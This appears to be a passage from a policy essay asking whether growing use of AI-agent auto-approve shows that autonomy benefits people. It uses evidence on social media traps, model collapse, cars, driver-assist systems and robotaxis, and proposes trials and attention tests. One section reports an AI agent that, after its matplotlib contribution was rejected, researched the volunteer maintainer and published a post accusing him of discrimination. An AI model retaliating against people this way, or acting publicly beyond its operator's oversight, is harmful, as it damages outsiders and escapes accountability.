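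Set the world without TikTok at zero. The average user's position is then −$24, since she would pay that much to return to it. She would also need $55 to quit alone, so staying off TikTok while her classmates use it must put her at about −$79. Given those two options she uses it, and an economist who looks only at that choice records a benefit of $55. (The $79 is rough, because the two prices come from questions with different scales.)

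A product is a collective trap if each person prefers to use it while others do, but many users would prefer that nobody had it. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, the most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

The same issue affects the Stanford estimate that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year, because the survey didn't ask people to imagine others giving up AI too. Part of that value may come from not falling behind colleagues who still have AI, but the survey can't show how much.

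The middle row of the table shows that the average TikTok user would still want $39 to quit even when the rest of the campus is also offered money to do the same. So an informal pact to quit would be fragile, because many of its members would prefer to stay on while the others left.

Traps also give companies a bad incentive, because a company can attract users by making life worse for people without its product instead of improving the product. The brief's examples are TikTok, which hides comments from people without an account, and X, which blocks them from seeing full threads.

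### How far to trust the prices

The joint deactivation never took place. The researchers had promised it only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Instagram participants put the chance of success at about 45%. Those who thought success more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so disbelief probably did not cause the negative result.

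Many users also declined to take part. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to hand over their account names. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The averages therefore probably overstate how bad Instagram is for students as a whole. Young adults at American universities may also fear missing out more than older people do.

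Students may also have chosen joint deactivation for reasons other than its effect on their own lives. The researchers would pay the other students whatever they required to deactivate, so a generous student might have chosen it to bring classmates money. Others might have disliked technology companies or disapproved of how much time people spend on their phones. To check for such motives, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Students put a large positive value on keeping those, and only 5% preferred a world without them. The questions therefore probably did not produce negative values by themselves, but a mild wish to be generous could still tip a close decision about Instagram without affecting the result for maps.

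The ranking of the two platforms also depends on how users are asked. TikTok comes out worse when money is at stake, but in a plain survey question, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform. The median Instagram user, unlike the average one, put a positive value of $10 on its existence. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together, which gives them a commercial interest in the result. The gap between quitting alone and quitting together is large enough to hold up despite most of these doubts, but it is much less certain whether Instagram does the average student more harm than good.

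The pattern may extend beyond social media. In a survey reported in a 2023 draft, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. The question was hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by saying yes.

### Self-control and the effects of quitting

People may also use a product more than they would like for reasons unrelated to other people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. When participants could set daily time limits on their own apps, 89% did so, and their social media use fell by 16%. Another treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used social media 8% less than the control group, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit.

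Allcott and colleagues use these results in an economic model to estimate that participants would have used social media 31% less without self-control problems. They value the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for American users. They also cite estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, so people can overuse a product and still gain a great deal from it. But those larger figures measure the value of using a platform while others use it, and they would be weaker evidence of benefit if much of that value came from avoiding exclusion.

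A time limit on social media helps someone who scrolls longer than she meant to, but it does little for someone in a collective trap, who will still miss her friends' plans if she logs off alone. Remedies for agents have the same limitation. A standing instruction that an executive writes at a calm moment may protect him from what he approves when he is tired at midnight, but it won't help a photographer who uses auto-approve only because her rivals do.

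Studies that paid people to leave social media temporarily have found small improvements in how they felt. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that deactivating Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections raised people's reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower monetary value on it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* reports smaller improvements from six weeks off before the 2020 election, of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Reason (2025) points out that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

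These people quit Facebook while their friends stayed. If staying off a popular platform were as unpleasant as the students expected, quitting alone should have made the quitters feel worse, but on average they felt slightly better. Facebook users in 2018 may have had less to miss than TikTok users in 2023. Or people may overestimate how much they will miss, a possibility Bursztyn and colleagues allow for. The distinction matters for policy because if the fear is exaggerated, people can find that out by taking a month off, but if it is accurate, they can escape only by acting together.

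### Parents who buy what they would ban

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for the same pressure in education. In their main experiment, 993 American parents of teenagers stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Each parent answered four times, supposing in turn that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One participant in 100 would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer for the percentage closest to the real one.

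Parents offered $1.83 more for each additional ten percentage points of use by other teenagers. Their offers were about $11, or more than 60%, higher at 80% use than at 20%.

The researchers also told a randomly chosen half of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had learned with unrestricted AI scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. The warning made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but hardly changed what they would pay. However, 57% of the parents who had read the warning preferred that no student use AI, compared with 44% of those who had read only about its benefits.

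Accurate information changed parents' opinion of a general ban but had almost no effect on their purchases. Someone who looked only at the purchases would have concluded that the warning didn't matter to parents. This casts some doubt on the view that once users know the facts, their uptake of a product shows whether it makes them better off.

The researchers tested whether parents were instead taking other families' use as a sign that AI works well. They varied how many teenagers parents were told, or asked to imagine, were using AI. Higher numbers did not significantly reduce support for a ban or improve parents' opinion of the product. One of these tests had only 200 participants and could have missed a moderate effect, but the results of both point towards social pressure.

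The experiment has other weaknesses. Because every parent saw all four levels of use side by side, some may have felt that their answers should rise with the level of use. About half of the people who reached the comprehension question failed it and could not continue. Among parents who explained why they supported a ban but let their own child use AI, the most common type of answer was about falling behind, but only about 20% mentioned it. In a second experiment that left out the information about AI's benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

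Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* concludes that parents influenced by other teenagers' use saw AI as more socially necessary than beneficial, which is a little too strong. Parents who had not read the warning believed on average that AI improved students' skills, and nearly 78% of all parents in the main experiment agreed that it would help their child now but worried about the long term. Many parents seem to have wanted AI both because it was useful and because other children had it.

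### A model in which sensible choices lower welfare

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) describe a different way individual gains can add up to a collective loss. Model collapse is the decline in accuracy and variety that can occur when developers train AI models on the output of earlier ones. In their mathematical model, widespread use of AI produces large amounts of AI-made text and images, which make later AI worse.

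Two people produce something together and share the benefit. Each can do their part by hand at a cost of c_h, have AI do it at a lower cost of c_a, or do nothing. If both work by hand, each receives a benefit of b. A part done by AI contributes as much as a human one when hardly anybody uses AI, but its quality falls as use spreads:

a = b − m·x

Here a is the benefit if AI does both parts, x is the share of people using AI, and m is the strength of model collapse. Over time, people copy whoever is doing better.

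If people would do the task without AI (b > 2c_h) and collapse is strong (m > 2(c_h − c_a)), some people keep working by hand and the share who use AI settles at 2(c_h − c_a)/m. Baumann and colleagues prove that everyone then ends up worse off on average than if AI had never arrived. The table uses values from one of their illustrations: b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2.

| Share of people using AI | Payoff from working by hand | Payoff from using AI | Average payoff |
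|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The first person to switch to AI gains half a point, and early adoption slightly raises the average. But people do better using AI than working by hand until half the population has switched, and by then everyone gets 2.25 points instead of 2.50. Someone who switches gets the full saving in effort but shares the loss in quality with a partner and every later user of AI. In this situation the average loss is 2(c_h − c_a)²/m, so it grows as AI saves each person more effort.

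The paper's title is broader than its results. In the model, AI always raises welfare when it does work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as transcribing routine meetings. It also raises welfare for any task if there is no collapse. When collapse is weak and people would have done the work anyway, AI raises welfare only if the effort saved outweighs the quality lost.

The grim result also depends on the strong assumptions that AI never does better work than people and that it gets worse as its use grows. AI already outperforms people at some tasks, and Claude Code improved in late 2025 while its use was growing fast. The model does not account for developers filtering their training data or improving their methods. Collapse could still slow progress in fields that depend on fresh human work, such as fiction or journalism. The model shows what would follow from a severe collapse,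 but it does not measure how severe collapse is.

Baumann and colleagues also consider habit. If people who use AI for dull work go on to use it for everything, a helpful use can increase a harmful one. Permission settings could have a similar effect if a user gets used to auto-approve while filing documents and leaves it on when she adds a payment card.

### What keeping up would mean for agents

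Neither study is about autonomy. The parents were buying access to an AI model, and a child who uses one for homework still decides what to ask and what to hand in. In the model by Baumann and colleagues, people choose whether to use AI but not whether a human approves what it does, so an agent that asks first is treated the same as one that never asks.

A collective trap in autonomy could arise, though. Suppose auto-approve saves the photographer $20 a day in time but costs her $30 a day in mistakes, so she would lose $10 a day by using it if speed didn't matter. Couples, however, tend to book whoever answers first. Switching to auto-approve wins her an extra $25 a day in bookings if her rivals still approve every reply, and keeps her from losing $25 a day if they have already switched. Either way, she is $15 a day better off with auto-approve, and the same is true of each rival. Once they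 have all switched, nobody has a speed advantage, and every photographer is $10 a day worse off than when they all approved replies by hand.

Every photographer regrets the change, but it is still good overall if the quick answers couples now get are worth more to them than $10 a day per photographer. When a booking moves from a slow business to a fast one, one photographer gains what the other loses, so the move itself causes no net loss. Anyone who calls the result harmful would have to show that the extra mistakes outweigh what clients gain.

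Competitive pressure on agent users is plausible, particularly in work where speed wins customers, but nobody has measured it. No study has yet asked users what they would pay for everyone in their trade to go back to approving agents' actions. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues suggest that firms may invest in AI for fear of falling behind, but their data cover only parents. Firms may also be able to resist the pressure, since a larger share expected to keep human review in VentureBeat's August survey than in its July one.

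### An agent attacks a volunteer

Direct harm to outsiders is easier to document. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library's code run faster. According to Willison (2026), the change answered a request the project had labelled a good first task. Shambaugh rejected it because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent then searched the internet for information about him and published a blog post about him. In an account quoted by PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, Shambaugh said the post accused him of discrimination and prejudice.

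Neither Shambaugh nor his project had agreed to any of this. Larson (2026) notes in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that matplotlib had a clear published policy on generative AI, and that the agent seems to have produced the attack within four days of starting work.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously with an explanation, which Shambaugh (2026) reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to fix bugs in scientific software, had given it little guidance and had not read the post before the agent published it. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after it published the post.

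Shambaugh cannot verify this account. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while posing as an agent. If the operator ordered the attack, the case shows how easily someone can use an agent to harass a stranger, but not what happens when nobody is checking the agent.

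The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and gave it its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. This isolation protected the operator but not other people, because the agent could still publish on the open internet.

Shambaugh's case, which he describes as the first of its kind, doesn't show how often such incidents happen. The more ordinary burden of reviewing what agents submit may matter more in total. An operator can have an agent send a project one more proposed change with almost no effort, but a volunteer has to read it. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes volunteer technical communities as facing "an agentic tidal wave". Usage figures would count each of those proposals as a task that somebody chose to delegate.

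### When the user's best choice is the worst one overall

A fully informed user can make a choice that is bad for everyone else. In a made-up example, an agent with full autonomy saves its user $10 worth of time on each task, but one task in 100 fails, which costs her $200 and other people $1,500. If she approves each task first, the checking takes $4 worth of her time and catches 80% of the failures.

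| Average per task | No agent | Agent with approval | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, less time spent approving | $0 | $6.00 | $10.00 |
| User's losses from failures | $0 | −$0.40 | −$2.00 |
| **User's net gain** | **$0** | **$5.60** | **$8.00** |
| Other people's losses from failures | $0 | −$3.00 | −$15.00 |
| **Net gain for everyone** | **$0** | **$2.60** | **−$7.00** |

Full autonomy is the best of the three options for the user, but the worst for everyone combined. She understands the agent correctly and isn't tired of prompts. Approval would cost her $4 a task and save her only $1.60, while the other $12 of savings would go to strangers. If a million people in her position chose full autonomy, uptake would be high, but every task would still do $7 more harm than good.

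The result depends on how much failures cost other people. If that cost were below $800 instead of $1,500, full autonomy would do more good than harm. Below $300, full autonomy would also be better than approval, because checking would cost more than it saved. For many everyday tasks, such as sorting a user's own files, failures cost other people well under $300.

Whether requiring approval helps also depends on whether people pay attention when they approve. If users caught only 39% of failures, the share of hidden defects that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, approval would be better than full autonomy but would still lose about $4 a task. If habituation cut the share to 10%, users would spend their time on prompts and catch almost nothing. Approval would then lose $9.30 a task, more than full autonomy, so a rule requiring it would make matters worse. In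 this example, approval produces a net benefit only if users catch at least about 65% of failures.

### Benefits to others, and making users pay

Defenders of uptake as evidence can reply that autonomy brings other people benefits, such as quicker answers for clients, as well as costs. Suppose each task done with full autonomy gives someone else a $10 benefit, which they lose if they have to wait for approval. Full autonomy then produces a net gain of $3 a task, slightly more than the $2.60 from requiring approval.

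Users have as little reason to consider these benefits to others as they have to consider the costs. Where the benefits are large and the risks small, people may grant their agents less autonomy than would be best for everyone. So neither high nor low uptake shows whether autonomy is desirable.

Another reply is that the law can make users pay for the harm they cause. If the user in the example had to compensate everyone her agent hurt, full autonomy would leave her $7 worse off per task and approval $2.60 better off, so she would choose approval without any rule telling her to. Even patchy enforcement would be enough. If victims recover their full losses with probability r, her net gains are

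full autonomy: $8 − $15r

approval: $5.60 − $3r

Approval becomes the better choice for her once r exceeds 20%. Liability also lets people use full autonomy where it does little harm, unlike a general approval requirement. If liability worked well, uptake would be much better evidence that autonomy was good overall, because users would be taking other people's losses into account.

But liability changes behaviour only if users know roughly how often their agents fail. If this user believed that her agent failed once in 1,000 tasks when it really failed once in 100, she would expect to make $8.30 a task from full autonomy and $5.66 from approval, even if she had to pay for all the damage. She would choose full autonomy and learn of her mistake when the claims arrived. A user without much money might not be able to pay them.

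Victims also have to discover the harm and trace it to somebody. A couple who never receive a reply may not know that an agent deleted their message. Shambaugh knew what had happened to him, but the agent's operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator remained anonymous even after coming forward. Shambaugh calls this kind of attack cheap to produce and hard to trace. Liability would influence such operators only if someone could connect an agent to the person running it.

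## Cars as a precedent

Cars are popular and can hurt strangers, and people have had a century to learn what their popularity means. More than nine in ten American households have one. Cars let people get to jobs, hospitals and relatives they could not otherwise reach. Crashes also kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, including thousands of pedestrians. The number of owners does not show how to weigh those benefits against those deaths, or how freely the owners chose to have a car.

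### How driving became hard to avoid

In *Street Rivals*, the historian Peter Norton describes a clash between motorists and pedestrians that came before Americans rebuilt their cities for cars. He argues that this clash is obscured by the common account that people preferred cars to streetcars and rebuilt their cities out of a "love affair" with the automobile.

According to Norton's *Fighting traffic*, most experts and city people in 1920 still thought motorists would have to conform to the city as they found it. By 1930, American cities were committed to accommodating cars. Norton attributes this reversal only partly to the growing number of cars and also credits people who fought for a future for cars in cities. One of them, Chicago Motor Club president Charles Hayes, feared that publicity about deaths would lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" and wanted to persuade the public that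 streets were made for vehicles (Norton, *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*). In 1925, Los Angeles adopted a traffic ordinance that gave cars priority, and it became a template for the rest of the country (Bunk collects several accounts of the period).

People who treat uptake as evidence of desirability can point out that Americans already owned about 8 million cars in 1920, before most of this rebuilding. Many of those buyers could still walk or take a streetcar, so their purchases were fair evidence that a car was worth its price to them, but much weaker evidence that they wanted streets without pedestrians or suburbs without shops.

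Later purchases are weaker evidence of what people prefer. A family in a suburb with no bus and no shop within walking distance will buy a car whether they love driving or hate it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Car ownership is therefore least informative where it is closest to universal. The family might still choose a car-based suburb over a dense city if they could have either, but owning a car doesn't show whether they would.

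Agents could become hard to avoid in the same way. If wedding venues started dealing only with other businesses' agents and expecting answers within seconds, the photographer would have to use an agent and put it on auto-approve to get work there. Her settings would show that she wants the work, but not that she wants an agent to act without her approval.

### The weight of other people's cars

Drivers also choose what kind of car to buy, and a heavy one protects its occupants partly by shifting danger onto other people. Between 1980 and 1998, yearly American sales of light trucks, SUVs and vans rose from about 2 million to 7 million, and their share of registered vehicles rose from 21% to 37% (NBER's *The Effect of Heavy Vehicles on Traffic Safety* (2003)).

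*The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) measures how much large vehicles protect their own occupants and how much they endanger everyone else. White estimated that for every million light trucks that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year. According to The Economist, quoted by Resources for the Future (2024), she found 4.3 additional fatal crashes among other people for each one that a light truck's occupants avoid. Her 2002 working paper put that ratio at about 2.5 to 1. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the method, but both versions find that the harm to others is larger than the protection.

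In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) compared people in vehicles of the same weight that had been hit by lighter or heavier ones. Their data covered 4.8 million vehicles or collisions that police recorded in eight states, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40–50% under three different statistical approaches. They estimated the total cost that drivers impose on others through crashes at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon.

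Each heavy vehicle gives other drivers a reason to buy one too, so demand may partly reflect an arms race that leaves drivers as a group worse off. In *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, Li (2009) used simulations to estimate that this pressure accounted for about 12% of the new light trucks sold in 2006. On that estimate, most buyers would have bought a light truck anyway, for its space, looks or towing power. Li also estimated that each truck imposes $2,444 in accident costs on others over its lifetime (in 2006 dollars), and that cost is the same whatever the buyer's motive.

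Some buyers may also be paying for protection they don't get. According to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, found that weight above about 4,000 pounds adds little to occupants' safety. The average American car already weighs 4,100 pounds. Additional weight does, however, continue to increase the danger to others. An analysis by The Economist, summarised in SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (2024), found that for every life the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks save, more than a dozen people in other vehicles die.

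Insurance and traffic law have not corrected this. White argued that no existing law or institution made drivers of heavy vehicles take account of the harm to others. Liability usually depends on who caused a crash, so a careful driver pays nothing extra for choosing a vehicle that makes other people's mistakes deadlier. An agent's user could be in a similar position if her liability depended only on whether she had been careless, and not on whether she had chosen a riskier level of autonomy than she needed.

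### Seat belts before and after the law

Low uptake can be as poor a guide to desirability as high uptake. About 14% of Americans wore seat belts in the early 1980s, before any state required it, although belts had been standard equipment since 1968. The figure was close to 60% by the early 1990s, when most states had a law, and is now about 91%. In Britain, front-seat belt use rose from around 40% to over 90% when a law took effect in 1983.

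Seat belts cut a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator. NHTSA estimates that they saved nearly 15,000 lives in 2017. Yet in 1983, six in seven Americans didn't wear them. Someone using revealed preference would have concluded that those people thought belts weren't worth the bother.

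Drivers could easily miss a benefit of that size because it was so rarely visible. The United States had about one road death for every 40 million miles driven in 1984, so a ten-mile trip carried a risk of roughly one in four million. If someone values avoiding death at $10 million, a typical figure in such calculations, wearing a belt on that trip is worth about

0.45 × (1/4,000,000) × $10,000,000 ≈ $1.13

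Buckling a seat belt took five seconds, worth 8 cents at $60 an hour. Even allowing for some discomfort, most people who didn't wear one were probably making a mistake by their own standards, and after thousands of safe trips they had no reason to notice it.

The main objection to seat belt laws is risk compensation, the idea that people who feel safer drive less carefully. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the safety rules of the 1960s had not reduced deaths overall, because better-protected drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this for belts in 2003 with US data. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence of more careless driving. However, their estimate of the lives saved was well below the government's.

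Seat belts are a precedent for requiring a safeguard that users neglect, but a poor one for requiring permission prompts. A belt works just as well when its wearer buckles it without thinking, but a prompt can become useless once users approve it out of habit. A limit that works without anyone's attention, such as a cap on what an agent can spend, is a closer match for the belt.

Public tolerance also matters. In the 1974 model year, new American cars had a device that kept them from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and many disconnected it. Before the end of 1974, Congress barred regulators from requiring it. Laws that fined people for not wearing seat belts came a decade later and lasted.

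### Drivers who supervise a car

Many cars on sale today can steer and control their own speed while a human watches the road, ready to take over. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A car in this mode resembles an agent on auto-approve whose user is supposed to be monitoring it. Researchers have filmed how drivers behave in these cars.

In one field trial, ten people drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a larger Volvo study, with 29 drivers in three groups.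 Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but only because its members were distracted from the beginning, for more than 30% of the time they used the system. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation through a month with a Tesla. Autopilot checked that drivers were engaged by sensing small movements of the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a silent reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

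The volunteers drove about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so many were unnecessary, like a permission prompt for a routine email. Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while escalations to louder alarms fell by 64%. Drivers learned how long they could look away before they needed to nudge the wheel. During and around the warnings, they spent more time on other activities and with both hands off the wheel than they had at first.

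A manufacturer that tracked only the louder alarms would have seen a 64% improvement. An agent's developer could make the same error by measuring only how quickly users answer prompts. The study was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. It also measured attention, not crashes, and shorter lapses may be less dangerous even if they are more frequent.

Drivers use some judgement about when to rely on automation. When the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) observed people's everyday driving, they were less likely to turn the system on in demanding conditions. But the Foundation also found that attention to driving fell after six weeks of practice, at least on easier roads. In everyday driving, people used the system more than 70% of the time, and that share stayed about the same for six to eight weeks, so usage figures alone would not have shown any change in attention.

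American regulators have acted on driver monitoring mainly after crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings after NHTSA found the system's safeguards against misuse inadequate. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. In September 2026, a Democratic House member was still urging the agency to address drivers falling asleep while using Tesla's systems (Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026)). The European Union instead requires new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers.

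Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance. One of the latest concerns a June 2026 crash in which a car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). These investigations are a reason to look closely at supervision, but we can't tell from them whether the cars crash more often than others without knowing how many miles they were driven.

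In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into traffic violations committed by Tesla's more advanced system, which is supposed to be used with a driver ready to stop the car. The inquiry covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports of violations, according to a Xinhua report carried by Sina Auto (2026). In six of those reports, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

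### Robotaxis and crashes per mile

Robotaxis have no driver to lose concentration. Waymo, the largest American operator, went from about 0.3 million driverless miles in 2021 to 40 million in 2024. That growth suggests people like the service, but the evidence for its safety comes from comparing it with human drivers over the same distance. The two main comparisons from 2026 come from IIHS researchers and from Waymo.

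| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. To make the records comparable, the researchers read each incident description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged that 78% of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars would not have been reported. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers in the same areas, at 1.28 per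 million miles compared with 4.06.

In its own analysis, Waymo counts every reported injury, however slight. It also raises the human rate to allow for unreported injuries and for the busier streets where its cars work. Because of these choices, both of its rates are more than twice as high as the IIHS rates. The percentage reduction is almost the same in both analyses, which is a good sign that it doesn't depend on one side's definitions. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

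Both comparisons depend on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and neither covers freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This is a real benefit but doesn't show better driving, and empty cars could offset it by adding traffic.

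Deaths are harder still to compare. The IIHS data contain no fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo. At the human rate of about 0.022 per million miles, 50 million miles would produce only 1.1 of them on average, and the chance of none at all would be

e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33

A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of driving fifty million miles without a fatal crash. That is far too few miles to compare fatal crash rates, although it is plenty for comparing rates of ordinary crashes.

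The results also cover only one company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other operators must report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Even with those limits, the robotaxi evidence counts against the rule that more autonomy is more dangerous. A Waymo has more autonomy than a Tesla on Autopilot, and the evidence for its safety is much better. With partial automation, a human has to stay alert while having little to do, which people are bad at. An agent that handles a narrow task without supervision may likewise be safer than one that relies on a bored user to catch its mistakes, provided somebody has measured how often it fails.

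### Where agents differ from cars

A driver has to pass a test before driving alone, but the photographer can turn on auto-approve the day she installs her agent. Most American drivers must also carry insurance that pays the people they injure. People who use agents generally don't have to carry similar insurance to cover harm to others, such as losing a stranger's booking.

Insurance provides evidence about safety as well as compensation. In Waymo's 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re, reported by NBC Bay Area, its cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. Claims are a useful check on the company's crash reports because they come from people who want compensation. If few people harmed by agents can make a claim, nobody will build up a similar record for agents.

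Crashes are also hard to miss. They damage the car, usually involve a second party who saw what happened, and often lead to a police report. Many still go unrecorded, but the people involved know about them, whereas people harmed by an agent may not know that anything happened.

Agents also lack an agreed unit for measuring error rates, like the mile for car crashes. Suppose one agent completes 100 tasks in 1,000 actions and makes two mistakes, while another completes the same tasks in 4,000 actions and makes four. The second agent makes twice as many mistakes per task but half as many per action. A developer could choose whichever unit made its product look better, or lower its error rate per action by having the agent work in smaller steps. Some miles are more dangerous than others, but a carmaker can't lower its crash rate this way because the length of a mile is fixed.

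Even if people agreed on a unit for measuring agents' errors, they would still need a human error rate to compare against. Police forces have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody knows how often photographers double-book when they answer their own email.

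## What evidence should settle how much autonomy to allow

Researchers could find out how often photographers double-book, with and without an agent, by checking a few hundred calendars over one wedding season. Much of the other evidence missing from the argument from uptake is just as ordinary, but collecting it costs money, and the companies that hold the data have little reason to publish disappointing results.

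The argument's first step, that people grant agents more autonomy over time, would be the easiest to check. A vendor could follow the same users for a year, include those who quit in the results, and compare users' settings on jobs of similar size. That would remove the effects of users joining or leaving and of tasks getting bigger, but it wouldn't show whether the change benefited anyone.

### Trials of autonomy levels

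A randomised trial could show how different levels of autonomy affect users. Suppose 3,000 self-employed people agree to use the same agent for three months. Researchers randomly assign a third to approve every action, a third to approve only payments and messages to new clients, and a third to use full auto-approve, then compare the groups' hours, income, mistakes and satisfaction. Random assignment makes it unlikely that careful people will be concentrated in one group.

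Researchers already assign autonomy this way in small experiments. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), some participants approved every message before their agent sent it, some had an agent that handled most of the work but left critical decisions to them, and others could only watch as the agent ran the whole conversation. The experiment was about trust and privacy concerns, but a trial of whether autonomy benefits users would have to measure results.

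Counting mistakes would take the most work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% of tasks to 0.5%, researchers need about 4,700 tasks in each of two groups. If an independent checker spends five minutes on each task, that is nearly 800 hours of work. For the same chance of detecting a fall from one task in 10,000 to one in 20,000, they need about 470,000 tasks per group and nearly 80,000 hours of checking. Researchers can therefore use trials to measure how useful autonomy is and how often it causes common mistakes, but rarely how often it causes disasters.

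Randomized trials have other weaknesses. People who strongly prefer their current settings may refuse random assignment, as many of METR's developers did. A three-month trial would end before the photographer could forget her own pricing rules, so it would miss that loss. If the auto-approve group wins bookings from the group that approves each action manually, the measured gain will partly be a transfer between users. Assigning whole towns to one setting would avoid most of that problem, but it takes far more participants.

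An easier method is to let users choose their setting again after the error audit described earlier. After checking 100 of her agent's actions, the photographer would see a menu that includes approval for payments only. A second group would see the menu without the audit record, because some people may change the setting just because they were reminded of it. If most people who had seen the record kept auto-approve, that would be good evidence of an informed preference.

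This method protects privacy fairly well, since she reads her own emails and the vendor learns only which setting she picks. But 100 actions will probably contain none of the rare errors, so she also needs the error rate for thousands of similar users. The vendor would have to supply that figure and could lower it by defining "error" narrowly, so an outside body should write the definition before anyone sees the results. Even then, the record would omit mistakes she can't recognise.

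### Measuring attention

Airports test security staff by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an innocent bag. A vendor could similarly plant errors in permission prompts to test whether people read them, and it would need very few. If 10,000 people each see 120 prompts a day and one prompt in 5,000 is a test, the vendor gets 240 results a day. After a month, it can estimate the overall share of planted errors that users catch to within about one percentage point. Each user sees a test only about every six weeks, which is too rarely to judge anyone individually. This partly addresses the worry about workplace surveillance, although an employer could plant more tests.

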